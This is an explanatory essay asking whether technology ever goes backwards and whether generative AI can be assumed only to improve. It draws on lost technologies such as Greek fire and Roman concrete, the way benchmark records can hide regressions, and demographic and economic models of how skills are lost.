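# Does technology ever go backwards, and can generative AI be assumed only to improve?

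## What does it mean for a technology to go backwards?

Technological regression is a decline in what people know how to make, are able to make, actually use, or can obtain at a given quality and price. Some crafts were lost when the people who practised them died, and some devices went out of use even though they worked well. People who plan around generative AI (models trained on large data sets to produce text, code, images, sound or video) mostly assume that, short of a catastrophe, next year's systems will be at least as good as this year's.

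The best-known form of the assumption comes from Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School. His book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) offers four rules for working with AI. Stanford Seed (2024), an institute at Stanford's business school that interviewed him about the book, gives the last rule as "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." This wording presents the idea as a working assumption, which people can act on without claiming it is true. Derek Sivers's reading notes suggest that the body of the book is firmer, saying that whatever AI the reader has today "is going to be" the worst they will ever use.

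People draw quite different advice from this. In a 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Mollick suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that no AI can yet do and trying them again whenever a new version comes out. In the Stanford interview he also faults start-ups for betting on solutions to the problems AI has today. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further in 2025. He argued that models improve so quickly that a company should build for abilities that are only just emerging and not spend much effort on working around current limits. His interviewer, Lenny, calls this "model maximalism" in *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*.

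These pieces of advice depend on the assumption to very different degrees. Retrying a list of failed tasks takes an afternoon, and if the list also included some tasks that used to work, it would reveal a decline as readily as a gain. A company that designs its product around an ability no model yet has is betting that the ability will arrive before the money runs out.

### Three claims inside one maxim

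The maxim usually combines three claims: that developers will not lose what they have achieved, that they will achieve more, and that the further gains will come at a steady rate. An article about Mollick's rules on the website Big Think makes all three within a few lines, describing today's AI as the worst anyone will ever use, AI as "only going to get better", and its capability as doubling every five to nine months, compared with two years for the power of computer chips.

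Mollick is more careful than that when he discusses the future. In the same article he calls further improvement "very likely" in the near term but adds that nobody knows how good the systems will get. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, an account of a webinar with him, lists four scenarios from his book. He thinks AI is unlikely to stay where it is and considers linear or exponential growth most likely. Those two rates would lead to very different results. If a quantity starts at 1, adding 1 each year brings it to 11 after ten years, while doubling it each year brings it to 1,024.

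None of these claims implies the next. For example, "more will come" does not follow from "nothing is lost". The historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old*, his book on technology in everyday use, that the paper-clip has kept the same design for decades. People still know how to make paper-clips, but nobody has made a much better one. Sceptics of today's AI methods expect something similar. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini illustrates their view with a tower. Each new storey brings the builder closer to the Moon, but there is a limit to how high the tower can go. Carlini sees no sign of a slowdown yet, but he recommends wide margins of error because that could change.

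Even when a technology does keep improving, the assumption that it will improve at a steady rate can fail just as easily. In March 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound, and one newspaper called the progress since the Wright brothers "a century's steady advance". Edgerton compares this with the X-15, a piloted rocket plane that flew every few weeks between 1959 and 1968 and reached Mach 6.7. Nearly all of the gain in speed came in the first six and a half decades, and the next three and a half added a few tenths of a Mach number. In 1968 it was right to expect higher speeds but badly wrong to expect them to keep rising at the earlier rate.

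### Four senses of regression

"Going backwards" is loose talk until one says what has fallen. At least four things can.

| What falls | What it means | What it would look like with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody knows how to make the thing any more | No team could train a comparable model, even with ample money and chips |
| Ability to produce | People know how, but lack the plant, materials, skilled staff or money | Engineers understand the method and cannot get the chips or the electricity |
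| Use | People could make or run the thing, and do not | A working model sits on a disk and nobody runs it |
| Quality or price of what is on offer | Buyers get something worse for the same money, or pay more for the same thing | A provider swaps in a weaker model and keeps the subscription price |

A technology can decline in one of these ways and hold steady in the others. American condom sales fell rapidly in the early 1960s, when the contraceptive pill arrived, and British use fell from the early 1970s. The knowledge and the industry survived, so manufacturers could meet demand when AIDS revived it in the 1980s. Edgerton puts world production capacity at 4.9 billion a year in 1981 and 12 billion by the mid-1990s. A fall in use also need not be a misfortune, since many people who gave up condoms had found something they liked better.

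Stagnation differs from all four because it means no further improvement, with nothing lost. The paper-clip is a fair example. The maxim would still be technically true if AI never improved again, because today's system would be the worst anyone would ever use, as well as the best. The maxim would be false if a user ended up with something worse.

How much a regression hurts depends on what people can use instead. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whose work Edgerton summarises, compared American railways with the canals and horse-drawn wagons that people would otherwise have used. He roughly estimated that railways added less than 5 per cent to the output of the American economy in 1890, so without them the country would have reached the same output one or two years later. By the same reasoning, the harm to a business that loses an AI model is the difference between that model and the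 next best one it can get, which is sometimes almost nothing.

### How a model reaches its users

How a generative model could get worse depends on how it is made. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, a developer feeds the program huge amounts of text or other data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output comes close to the data. The result is a file. It contains the weights but not the training text, as Mollick explains in a line that Sivers copied out. The file does not wear out, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

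Most people never hold such a file. They use a hosted model over the internet, while the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The provider can therefore change the model, restrict it or switch it off. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run. These developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The provider of a hosted model can replace its weights without changing its name, so the name identifies the model less precisely than users may think. For customers who need a model that stays the same, providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say they will not change.

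The product layer surrounds the weights and consists of the instructions, settings, memory and software that turn a model into something like ChatGPT. It can change while every weight stays the same, and it can also determine which model a user gets. According to Lenny, OpenAI's products combine several specialised models, some of which the company chose because they are fast or cheap. In 2025, this kind of arrangement gave Mollick a brief counterexample to his own maxim. He complained, in a remark that Willison reproduced, that unless you pay for the choice of model and know which one to pick, asking GPT-5 a question sometimes gets you the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the switch can come in the middle of a conversation.

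Developers and outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies also write private tests for their own purposes, since a model may get 99.95 per cent of one kind of task right and only 60 per cent of another. A benchmark score describes how a particular model, run with particular settings, performed on those tasks. The score can change if the settings or the surrounding software change.

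### Why a record score cannot fall

Much of the public evidence for AI progress consists of records, meaning the best results any model has achieved so far. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, and each is tested on the same benchmark.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the release | 70 | 75 | 73 | 78 | 74 |
| Record so far | 70 | 75 | 75 | 78 | 78 |

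The record after each release is the larger of the old record and the new score, so it can rise or stay level but never drop. Twice in this series the company released a model that was worse than the one before. Both times the record line stayed flat, so a reader who saw only that line would mistake the regression for a pause.

The quality users get depends on which models are still available to them. If the company switches off each old model when it releases a new one, its customers drop from 78 to 74 while the record stays at 78. If it had published the weights of the fourth release, anyone with a copy could keep using a model that scores 78. The maxim holds for someone who started with the first release, because no later release scores as low as 70, but it fails twice for someone who started with the second, at 73 and at 74. If the models improve for long enough, the dips no longer fall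 below an early user's starting point, which is perhaps why the maxim feels so safe to people who have used these systems for years.

Records also tend to rise when nothing improves. If every release were equally good and scores were spread evenly between 70 and 80 by luck, the average score would be 75, but the expected record after n releases would be 70 + 10 × n/(n + 1). That is 75 after one release, 76.7 after two and 78.3 after five. A rise of a point or two may therefore be luck, but a rise much bigger than the spread of scores needs a real improvement to explain it.

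A technology can also get worse in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a new OpenAI model as highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wanted, and unpopular with most of the people who had tried it.

The same thing happened to the X-15 as to the fourth release in the table. Its speeds remained on record after the flights ended in 1968. In the early 1990s, one of its pilots was still lamenting that he was among the fastest aeroplane pilots in the world, because he thought he was too old for the honour.

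### The history of invention and the history of use

Timelines of technology can't show decline either if they record only firsts, because a first remains a first even if people later stop using the technology. Edgerton complains that timelines date each technology by its invention or first use, putting flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, contraception in 1955 and the internet in 1965. A recent example is Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), a chart by Max Roser that begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago and runs past the present. Roser made it to convey how much can change within a lifetime, and it does this well. For instance, he highlights the 66 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to the first Moon landing. But the chart has no entry for December 1972, when the last astronauts to walk on the Moon so far went home.

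A history of use covers how many people relied on a technology, when, and what else they could have used. In such a history, Edgerton writes, technologies "not only appear, they also disappear and reappear". Cable television declined in the 1950s and came back in the 1980s. India had 75 million cases of malaria in 1951, began spraying the insecticide DDT in 1953, and was down to 50,000 cases by 1961. Then the authorities failed to deal with new outbreaks, and by the late 1970s there were perhaps 50 million cases again, so the World Health Organization had to bring back methods that DDT had displaced. A timeline of inventions would include DDT but leave out the return of malaria and of the older methods. Edgerton adds that most engineers and scientists have always worked mainly on running and maintaining things. Such a timeline omits this work because it produces no inventions, yet malaria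 returned in India because the spraying was not followed up.

Most of the old technologies Edgerton describes lasted far longer than the usual story allows, so he is not predicting decline. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and the use of electricity and of cars was still growing more than a century after their introduction. Use of a technology typically peaks decades after its invention. Mollick made a similar point about AI when he told Big Think that even if work on the core models stopped now, people would have "another ten years" of making them work better with tools and in industry. The ten years are a guess, but the guess is about use, so it could prove right even if the models set no new records.

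## How often has a technology been lost altogether?

A timeline of firsts leaves out technologies that have disappeared, so finding out how often that happens means searching for them. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, searched and could not find any. He told the science reporter Robert Krulwich, in NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never* (2011), that no species of technology had "ever gone globally extinct on this planet". He meant that every kind of tool and device is still made somewhere.

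Krulwich promised to find a counterexample within half an hour. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Palaeolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and people were still making all of them. He then asked his listeners for suggestions and sent Kelly the three he thought most likely to be extinct: the corvus, a spiked boarding bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships; the ferrite memory cores of early computers and jukeboxes; and radium suppositories. In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly replies that he found gangplanks for boats, ferrite cores made for other purposes, and radioactive devices for treating the rectum. Krulwich conceded, although Kelly admitted that it "may be a game of semantics" whether these were the same species as Krulwich's three.

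Kelly's standard is easy to meet, because a technology survives if one workshop anywhere in the world still makes it, at any price and for however few buyers. *Immortal Technologies*, his earlier essay on The Technium, cites an archaeologist's estimate that about 5,000 American hobbyists chip more than a million new flint points a year. The knowledge of how to make stone tools is well preserved, but their use has collapsed. In the same essay, Kelly also makes the softer claim that technologies don't die "with very few exceptions", and names Greek fire (a Byzantine weapon) and the quipu (the knotted strings on which the Incas kept accounts).

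Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who built a "historical tech tree" of inventions, reached a similar conclusion after going through the famous candidates. Some are hoaxes or tall tales, such as the heat ray with which Archimedes supposedly set fire to Roman ships. Others, such as the glass flowers that Leopold and Rudolf Blaschka made for Harvard, required rare skill but no secret process. For others still, the exact original process is unknown, but engineers can now get the same result another way. The remaining confirmed losses are marginal. For example, Girolamo Segato, a 19th-century Italian, found a way to turn corpses to something like stone while keeping their shape and colour, but he destroyed his notes shortly before he died. Few people have tried to repeat his process, and none have succeeded.

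### Ten degrees of loss

In *Technically Lost*, Matthijs Maas (2026) takes up Fortier-Dubois's argument and distinguishes five ways a technology can be lost. Every original object may be gone, or people may have forgotten that the technology existed. They may also have lost the recipe, the meaning of objects they still have, or the means of manufacturing something they fully understand. Museums hold many Roman dodecahedra, which are small hollow metal objects that anyone could copy, but no one knows what they were for. The purpose of Greek fire is known, but its recipe is lost. A technology can be lost in several of these ways at once.

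He also ranks losses by degree.

| Degree | Maas's name for it | Condition of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Memory mirage | Nobody ever had it, as with Archimedes' heat ray |
| 0 | Memetically fragile | In use, but its supply chain or know-how would be hard to rebuild |
| 1 | Obsolete | Mostly superseded, though people still make and use it |
| 2 | Senescent | Nobody makes it, but restarting would be trivial |
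| 3 | Withered | Understood in theory, but restarting would mean rebuilding skills or factories |
| 4 | Prodigal | Lost and later rediscovered, like the flexible rubber of early Mesoamerica |
| 5 | Obsolete enigma | The exact method is unknown, but something else does the job as well |
| 6 | Exhausted resource | An essential material has run out |
| 7 | Genuine loss | Nobody knows how to make it, as with Segato's petrified bodies |
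| 8 | "Dark matter" | Nobody remembers that it existed |

The scale combines how much knowledge has gone with what happened afterwards, so a technology can move up or down it while knowledge of the technology stays the same. Greek fire would have been a genuine loss in 1500. It became an obsolete enigma when armies acquired flamethrowers and napalm, although nobody had learned anything new about the Byzantine recipe.

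Maas ends by asking which technologies are lost, unrecovered and "(arguably) unequalled", and he lists only one, the Electronium. The American bandleader Raymond Scott began building this machine in the 1950s to compose and perform music. He made several versions and sold one to the record company Motown. According to 99% Invisible's *Player Piano*, the machine worked, but nobody can now figure out how to get it running again.

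Raymond Scott's Electronium is a weak example of a lost technology. The Motown machine still exists, and *Electronium Restoration* (2010), a post on a blog about Scott, reports that hundreds of his schematics and wiring diagrams survive too. Engadget's *AI brought a 60-year old music-making machine to life* calls the machine unfinished, so it is unclear how much there was to lose. The designer Yuri Suzuki and his team have since re-created it in software, with the help of some unpublished schematics and Google's Magenta, an AI system for music, according to Design Week's *Pentagram’s Yuri Suzuki reimagines AI Motown instrument*. If the technology is defined as "a machine that composes music", generative AI has surpassed it. Only Scott's particular arrangement of analogue circuits, with the sound it produced, has yet to be recovered.

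Segato's method is missing from the final list, even though Maas uses it as his example of a genuine loss. So the number of technologies lost and never equalled is zero, one or two, depending on small decisions about which cases to count.

### Greek fire

Three better-known cases show how much can be recovered without the original recipe. Byzantine crews used Greek fire at sea from about 673 until at least the 1180s (Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides, 2026, *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*). They heated a flammable liquid, put it under pressure with a pump and sprayed it, burning, through a metal tube at the bow. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. The emperors kept the recipe secret, and enemies who captured the equipment could not make it work.

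Scholars now widely agree that Greek fire was based on petroleum, according to Haldon (2006), *‘Greek fire’ revisited*. A 10th-century Byzantine manual lists sources of crude oil north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus. Chemists long thought the secret ingredient was quicklime, which heats up in water, or saltpetre, which would have made Greek fire an early gunpowder, but there is no sign of gunpowder in the West before the 14th century. Scholars still disagree about how crews launched it. The historian Th. Korres, who accepts that it was based on petroleum, argues that they catapulted it in containers.

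John Haldon, a historian of Byzantine warfare, also helped to build a working version for television. In the programme reviewed in Thacker's *Let Slip the Cogs of War* (2003), the flamethrower leaked alarmingly but burned up a small target boat with crude oil. The catapult did the boat no damage, but this counts only slightly against Korres because its glass balls held an improvised mixture of fuel and mayonnaise. A replica of Haldon's using Crimean oil threw flames 10 to 15 metres, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire*. Fuller, Clevely and Sowter (2025), in *πυρ*, calculate that the crew would have needed about 60 kilopascals (roughly six-tenths of an atmosphere) above atmospheric pressure to throw a liquid 15 metres, which they judge well within Byzantine means.

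The original recipe and the design of the apparatus are still missing, and it is hard to say when they were lost. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides write that the recipe was lost when the empire fell in 1453, but they also think the Byzantines may have forgotten how to propel the flame before then, or lost the territory that supplied the oil, in which case they still knew how to make the weapon but lacked the material. Historians can't recover the recipe by experiment alone, because they have no authentic sample to compare their mixtures with. But armies have had something at least as destructive since the 20th century, some 700 years after the last reliable reports of the Byzantine weapon.

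### Damascus steel

Damascus steel is the patterned steel of Middle Eastern swords. Smiths forged it from small ingots of high-carbon steel called wootz, which came mostly from India. Production dwindled in the 18th and 19th centuries and had stopped by the early 20th. Smiths elsewhere could imitate the look by folding different steels together, but for several generations nobody could produce the pattern from a single ingot.

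In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made blades whose pattern and internal structure closely matched the museum pieces. They traced the pattern to bands of hard iron carbide, which formed when the ingot contained tiny amounts of elements such as vanadium. They suggested that the craft failed when the ore changed. If so, the old smiths did not know why their method worked and could not fix it when it stopped working. In 2006 a group in Dresden reported carbon nanotubes in a 17th-century sabre, but it is unsettled how much these contributed to the blade.

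Maas writes that the steel still "cannot be reliably reproduced", partly because the original ores have run out. That is fair if it means steel made from those ores by the original smiths, but Verhoeven and Pendray could produce the same pattern and structure by controlling the impurities. Modern materials have long been better for cutting or fighting. The technology was lost for perhaps a century or two, and very little of it is still missing.

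### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set under water. They used it for harbours and for the Pantheon in Rome, which still has the largest unreinforced concrete dome in the world. After the western empire fell, builders in most of Europe gave up large concrete structures, but the break was never complete. Medieval masons went on using lime mortar, and scribes copied out the instructions of the Roman architect Vitruvius. Well over a thousand years later, in the 18th and 19th centuries, European engineers took up concrete on a large scale again, by then developing new cements.

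Later builders did not know exactly why some Roman concrete lasted so well. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the Romans had mixed in quicklime while it was still reactive, which heated the mixture and left small white lumps of lime. When water enters a crack, the lumps dissolve and fill the crack with new mineral. The team made concrete this way, cracked it and ran water through the cracks. After two weeks the water no longer got through, while samples without quicklime did not heal. Vitruvius describes using lime that is already wet, but in 2025 the same group reported finding dry quicklime already mixed with ash at a building site in Pompeii buried by the eruption of Vesuvius. This is good evidence that some builders used the method Masic proposed, but it does not show that all Roman concrete was made that way.

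The popular comparison between lasting Roman concrete and crumbling modern concrete is unfair because it leaves out the Roman buildings that fell down. Much modern concrete fails because the steel inside it rusts, but that steel allows engineers to build long, thin spans that the Romans could not. Modern engineers can make more durable concrete when a client will pay for it.

Maas classifies Damascus steel as an obsolete enigma in one place and as a prodigal technology in another, and he does the reverse with Roman concrete. Either label is defensible, but the choice changes the count of "lost technologies".

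### Regional losses that lasted for centuries

Kelly's test covers the whole planet, but most people have had to depend on the technology available where they lived. Regional losses were common. Maas notes that Polynesians in some places stopped making pottery, bows or ocean-going canoes. The cities of the Indus Valley had large-scale sanitation, and he finds nothing comparable until the Romans 2,500 years later. He also quotes the historian Beatrice Heuser, who writes that people repeatedly forgot military inventions before the late 18th century. For instance, the ancient Greeks had the crossbow, but the Byzantines of the 12th century seem to have thought it was a new barbarian weapon.

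Some of these entries are weaker than others. Maas himself corrects Heuser's account of the trebuchet, a stone-throwing engine. He also lists the Middle East's loss of the wheel and the ox-cart between the 5th and 19th centuries. Abandoning them may have been sensible, because pack camels were cheaper to run and did not need roads.

Post-Roman Britain is harder to explain as a choice. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins bases his case for decline on ordinary objects that survive in large numbers. Under Roman rule even modest households had well-fired pottery, which workshops turned on a wheel and sold over long distances. Roman government in Britain ended around 410. During the 5th century the potter's wheel went out of use, and people shaped their pots by hand from local clay. Ward-Perkins estimates that the wheel didn't return for almost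 300 years. Britons also stopped making bricks and roof tiles and building in mortared stone. When the abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Monkwearmouth in the 670s, he had to bring masons and glaziers from Gaul. Ward-Perkins argues that in some respects Britain fell below its level before the Roman conquest, when southern Britons already had wheel-made pots and coins.

Those masons and glaziers also show that the knowledge had survived. Potters in Gaul and around the Mediterranean had never stopped using the wheel. By Kelly's standard, no pottery technology was lost in the 5th century, but the decline in the pots people could buy in Britain lasted for about ten generations.

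Archaeologists disagree about how suddenly Britain lost its Roman craft skills. New Roman coins almost stopped reaching Britain soon after 400, and excavators use coins to date their finds, so a workshop that kept going until 450 can look as if it closed in 410. In 2020 the National Trust announced that radiocarbon dates placed a mosaic at Chedworth villa in Gloucestershire after 424, so at least one landowner could still find skilled craftsmen a decade or more after Roman rule had ended. Other scholars point to farmland that stayed in continuous use. These findings suggest a more gradual decline, but the outcome remains much as Ward-Perkins describes it, because no one has found a British industry producing wheel-made pottery in the 6th century.

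Greece lost a more basic technology, writing. Linear B was a script of about 90 syllable signs, plus signs for goods, in which the Greek palaces of the late Bronze Age kept their accounts. The palaces burned around 1200 BC and the script disappeared with them. For about 400 years, Greeks on the mainland left no writing that we know of. When they wrote again, in the 8th century BC, they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. Nobody could read Linear B for more than 3,000 years, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The script was vulnerable because so few people needed it. Scholars who study the handwriting at Pylos, one of the palaces, attribute its tablets to a few dozen scribes.

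Archaeologists used to call the following centuries a dark age, with poverty and isolation throughout Greece. Excavations at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, weakened that picture in the early 1980s by uncovering a building nearly 50 metres long from about 950 BC, with rich burials and imported goods. Greek potters kept using the wheel throughout the period. On Cyprus people continued to write in a related syllabic script, which some of them used for Greek. Mainland Greeks may have written on wood or leather that has rotted away, but archaeologists have found no direct evidence of this. The case for a general collapse of skill is therefore weaker than it was fifty years ago, though the mainland still seems to have lost writing. The alphabet that later restored it was easier to learn than the old script.

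### What the catalogues cannot count

A list of lost technologies can include only those that left a trace. Between the 9th and 14th centuries, craftsmen in the Middle East printed texts from cast tin plates. Maas reports that this industry was forgotten so thoroughly that scholars rediscovered it only recently. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device for calculating the positions of the Sun and Moon, is known from a single shipwreck. According to the forum essay *How humanity forgot more than it ever knew*, comparable gearing does not reappear in the record for more than a thousand years. If the ship had reached port, someone would probably have melted down the bronze eventually, and historians would have dated the first such machines to the Middle Ages. Techniques that used wood, fibre or speech are even less likely to have left a trace.

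Methods also disappear from technologies that survive. Long Now's *Why technology extinction is rare* agrees with Kelly about finished technologies but argues that people often forget the steps that led to them. Many people knap flint today, but none of them practises all the clumsy techniques that came before the good ones. The same post mentions that Kelly once found a system of paper cards for organising information that, as far as he could tell, had gone extinct. This seems to conflict with his claim on the radio, unless the system is counted as a form of card index rather than a technology of its own.

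The answer depends heavily on how broadly a technology is defined. People still have weapons that spray burning liquid, but they no longer have the mixture that the Byzantines used in 673. Under a broad enough definition nothing has been lost, but a loss could be counted every time a craftsman retires if the definition is narrow enough. The historical record is reassuring mainly about broadly defined technologies, which for generative AI would mean language models in general rather than one particular model.

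Calculating a base rate from a list of losses requires knowing how many technologies there have ever been, and nobody does. Even if a researcher picked 100 old technologies at random and found all of them still in production, the true rate of loss could be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no losses about one time in twenty. Kelly's and Krulwich's catalogue pages were also far from random. They listed mass-produced goods that thousands of Americans had bought, and the test covered little more than a century in a country that had not collapsed.

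The catalogues therefore support a rough comparison but not a percentage. After years of public searching, nobody has produced an agreed example of a technology that many people used, that a literate society described, and that engineers today can neither make nor match. Temporary and regional losses are much easier to find. Maas lists about twenty, including modern ones such as the F-1 engine of the Moon rockets. The older losses often outlasted the states in which they began.

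## Why does technical knowledge disappear, with or without a catastrophe?

A craft that nobody has fully written down survives only if each generation learns it from the one before. Learners make mistakes and experts die, so a skill can fade without anyone deciding to give it up. Two mathematical models describe how this could happen. In one, people slowly get worse at something they still do, and in the other, they forget how to do something because they have stopped doing it. Both models come from the study of societies without printing, but rich countries with full archives have lost technical knowledge too.

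### Too few people to learn from

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that now lies under the Bass Strait. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to come from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the islanders lost skills because isolation had left them with too few people to learn from.

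His model has N learners, each of whom tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Two numbers describe the copying:

- α (alpha) is the distance by which the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied. It is large when a skill is hard to learn.
- β (beta) measures how widely the results spread. It is large when learners draw very different lessons from the same demonstration.

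Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On this curve the average lies 0.577β above the most common result, and the best of N results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above it, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The best person in a generation is therefore β ln N better than the average one. If everyone copied that person perfectly, average skill would rise by β ln N. Imperfect copying changes it by a further −α + 0.577β, so overall:

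change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. The critical number of learners is therefore e^(α/β − 0.577). The skill improves if there are more learners than this and decays if there are fewer. For a skill with α/β = 7, the critical number is about 616. For a harder skill, with α/β = 8, it is about 1,674, because each extra unit of α/β multiplies the critical number by 2.72.

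The table gives the change in average skill per generation for both skills, in units of β.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 300 | −0.72 | −1.72 |

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and arrives at about 1,000 learners for each craft, or 800 without the older people who would rarely take up anything new. At 800, the easier skill in the table still improves while the harder one decays. This would explain why the islanders' stone tools became somewhat finer while their bone tools disappeared. It would also explain why a lost skill stayed lost. A gifted islander could reinvent it, but too few people would learn it well enough to pass it on.

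Other researchers have suggested that the islanders gave up tools they did not need in their climate. Henrich counters with the example of the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place at the other end of the Pacific. They sewed capes and moccasins, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They also had neighbours on the mainland to learn from. Henrich also cites the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, whose first settlers must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. When the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers visited in the early 20th century, the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for travel beyond the island group.

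### How well the model has held up

The Tasmanian evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only artefact that archaeologists can show the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and mined ochre, all of which were harder. If small populations lose the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points. Even the apparent end of fishing about 3,800 years ago, once the most striking loss, is uncertain, because the older fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

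Henrich anticipated part of this. He wrote that the Tasmanians had lost many tools "or never developed" them, and he thinks a small population could explain either. This reasonably defends the model, but a tool people never had is not an example of technology going backwards.

Another dispute concerns whom people copy. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, while in the model everyone copies the best person on the island. Henrich had already worked out that if learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so skills change more slowly but the critical number of learners stays the same. However, if people never seek out experts, or just do what most others do, population size makes no difference to average skill. In a 2016 reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural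 evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that people do seek out experts when it matters. The Aka of central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters.

The anthropologist Dwight Read raised the broader objection that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies, as summarised in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*. Comparisons across societies give some support to each side. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that also considered another possible cause, such as the risk of going hungry, and in six of them population size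 had no effect. Henrich and colleagues reply that those studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A small group that trades widely may have thousands of people to learn from. They are right about the theory, but this also means that a negative result is weak evidence against it unless somebody has measured those contacts.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put players into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for a computer game. Each player watched a demonstration of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then repeatedly chose one to build and could learn from other group members between attempts. Larger groups more often improved on what they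 had seen, lost less of what they had learned, and were more likely to retain both skills. Henrich's model predicts this pattern, although the experiment lasted a single session and did not span generations.

A later experiment with paper aeroplanes found the reverse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes flew further over successive "generations" when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. Larger groups did produce better planes to copy, but the researchers suspect that participants had too much to remember and so copied less selectively. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that everyone can spot the best person and study them without effort.

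Vaesen, a leading critic of Henrich's model, had earlier concluded in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that it "largely withstands" changes to its assumptions. The general point about imperfect copying is well supported, but the figure of 616 should not be applied to any real craft, because nobody has measured α and β for one and people can partly make up for a lack of good teachers by practising more.

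### Techniques that nobody practises

Skills can also disappear while there are still plenty of people, if too few of them want the product. Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008) built an economic model of this possibility in *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times*. In the model, each technique makes one kind of good and has a fixed cost, such as building a kiln. When more people buy goods, more techniques can cover their costs. Adults teach the next generation only the techniques they use, so a technique that goes unused for one generation is forgotten.

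Suppose a plague or a run of bad harvests reduces the population. Demand falls, the least profitable techniques become unprofitable, and their owners abandon them. When the harvests recover, nobody remembers those techniques. The economy now produces less and can't feed as many people as before, so the population recovers only as fast as people rediscover the old methods or invent new ones.

In the model, the number of techniques worth running is proportional to L^(a/(1+a)), where L is the working population and a is a number below one half that describes how much extra output comes from using more of any one good. If a is one third, the exponent is one quarter, and halving the population reduces the number of techniques worth running by about 16 per cent. If people discover 1 per cent more techniques in each generation, recovery takes about 18 generations, or some 450 years. These values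 are only illustrative, but they show how a brief shock could do damage that lasts for centuries.

The main historical example is building in fired brick. Roman contractors had bricks made in advance and delivered to the site, so they could build the enormous Baths of Caracalla in five years. After the western empire collapsed, there were few orders on that scale. Builders north of the Alps apparently stopped using fired brick in about the 5th century and resumed only in the 12th. Medieval cathedrals of similar size often took 50 to 100 years. Aiyar and colleagues blame the slower pace on the lost division of labour, although cathedral chapters also ran out of money and had to pay for far more carving than a bath-house needed.

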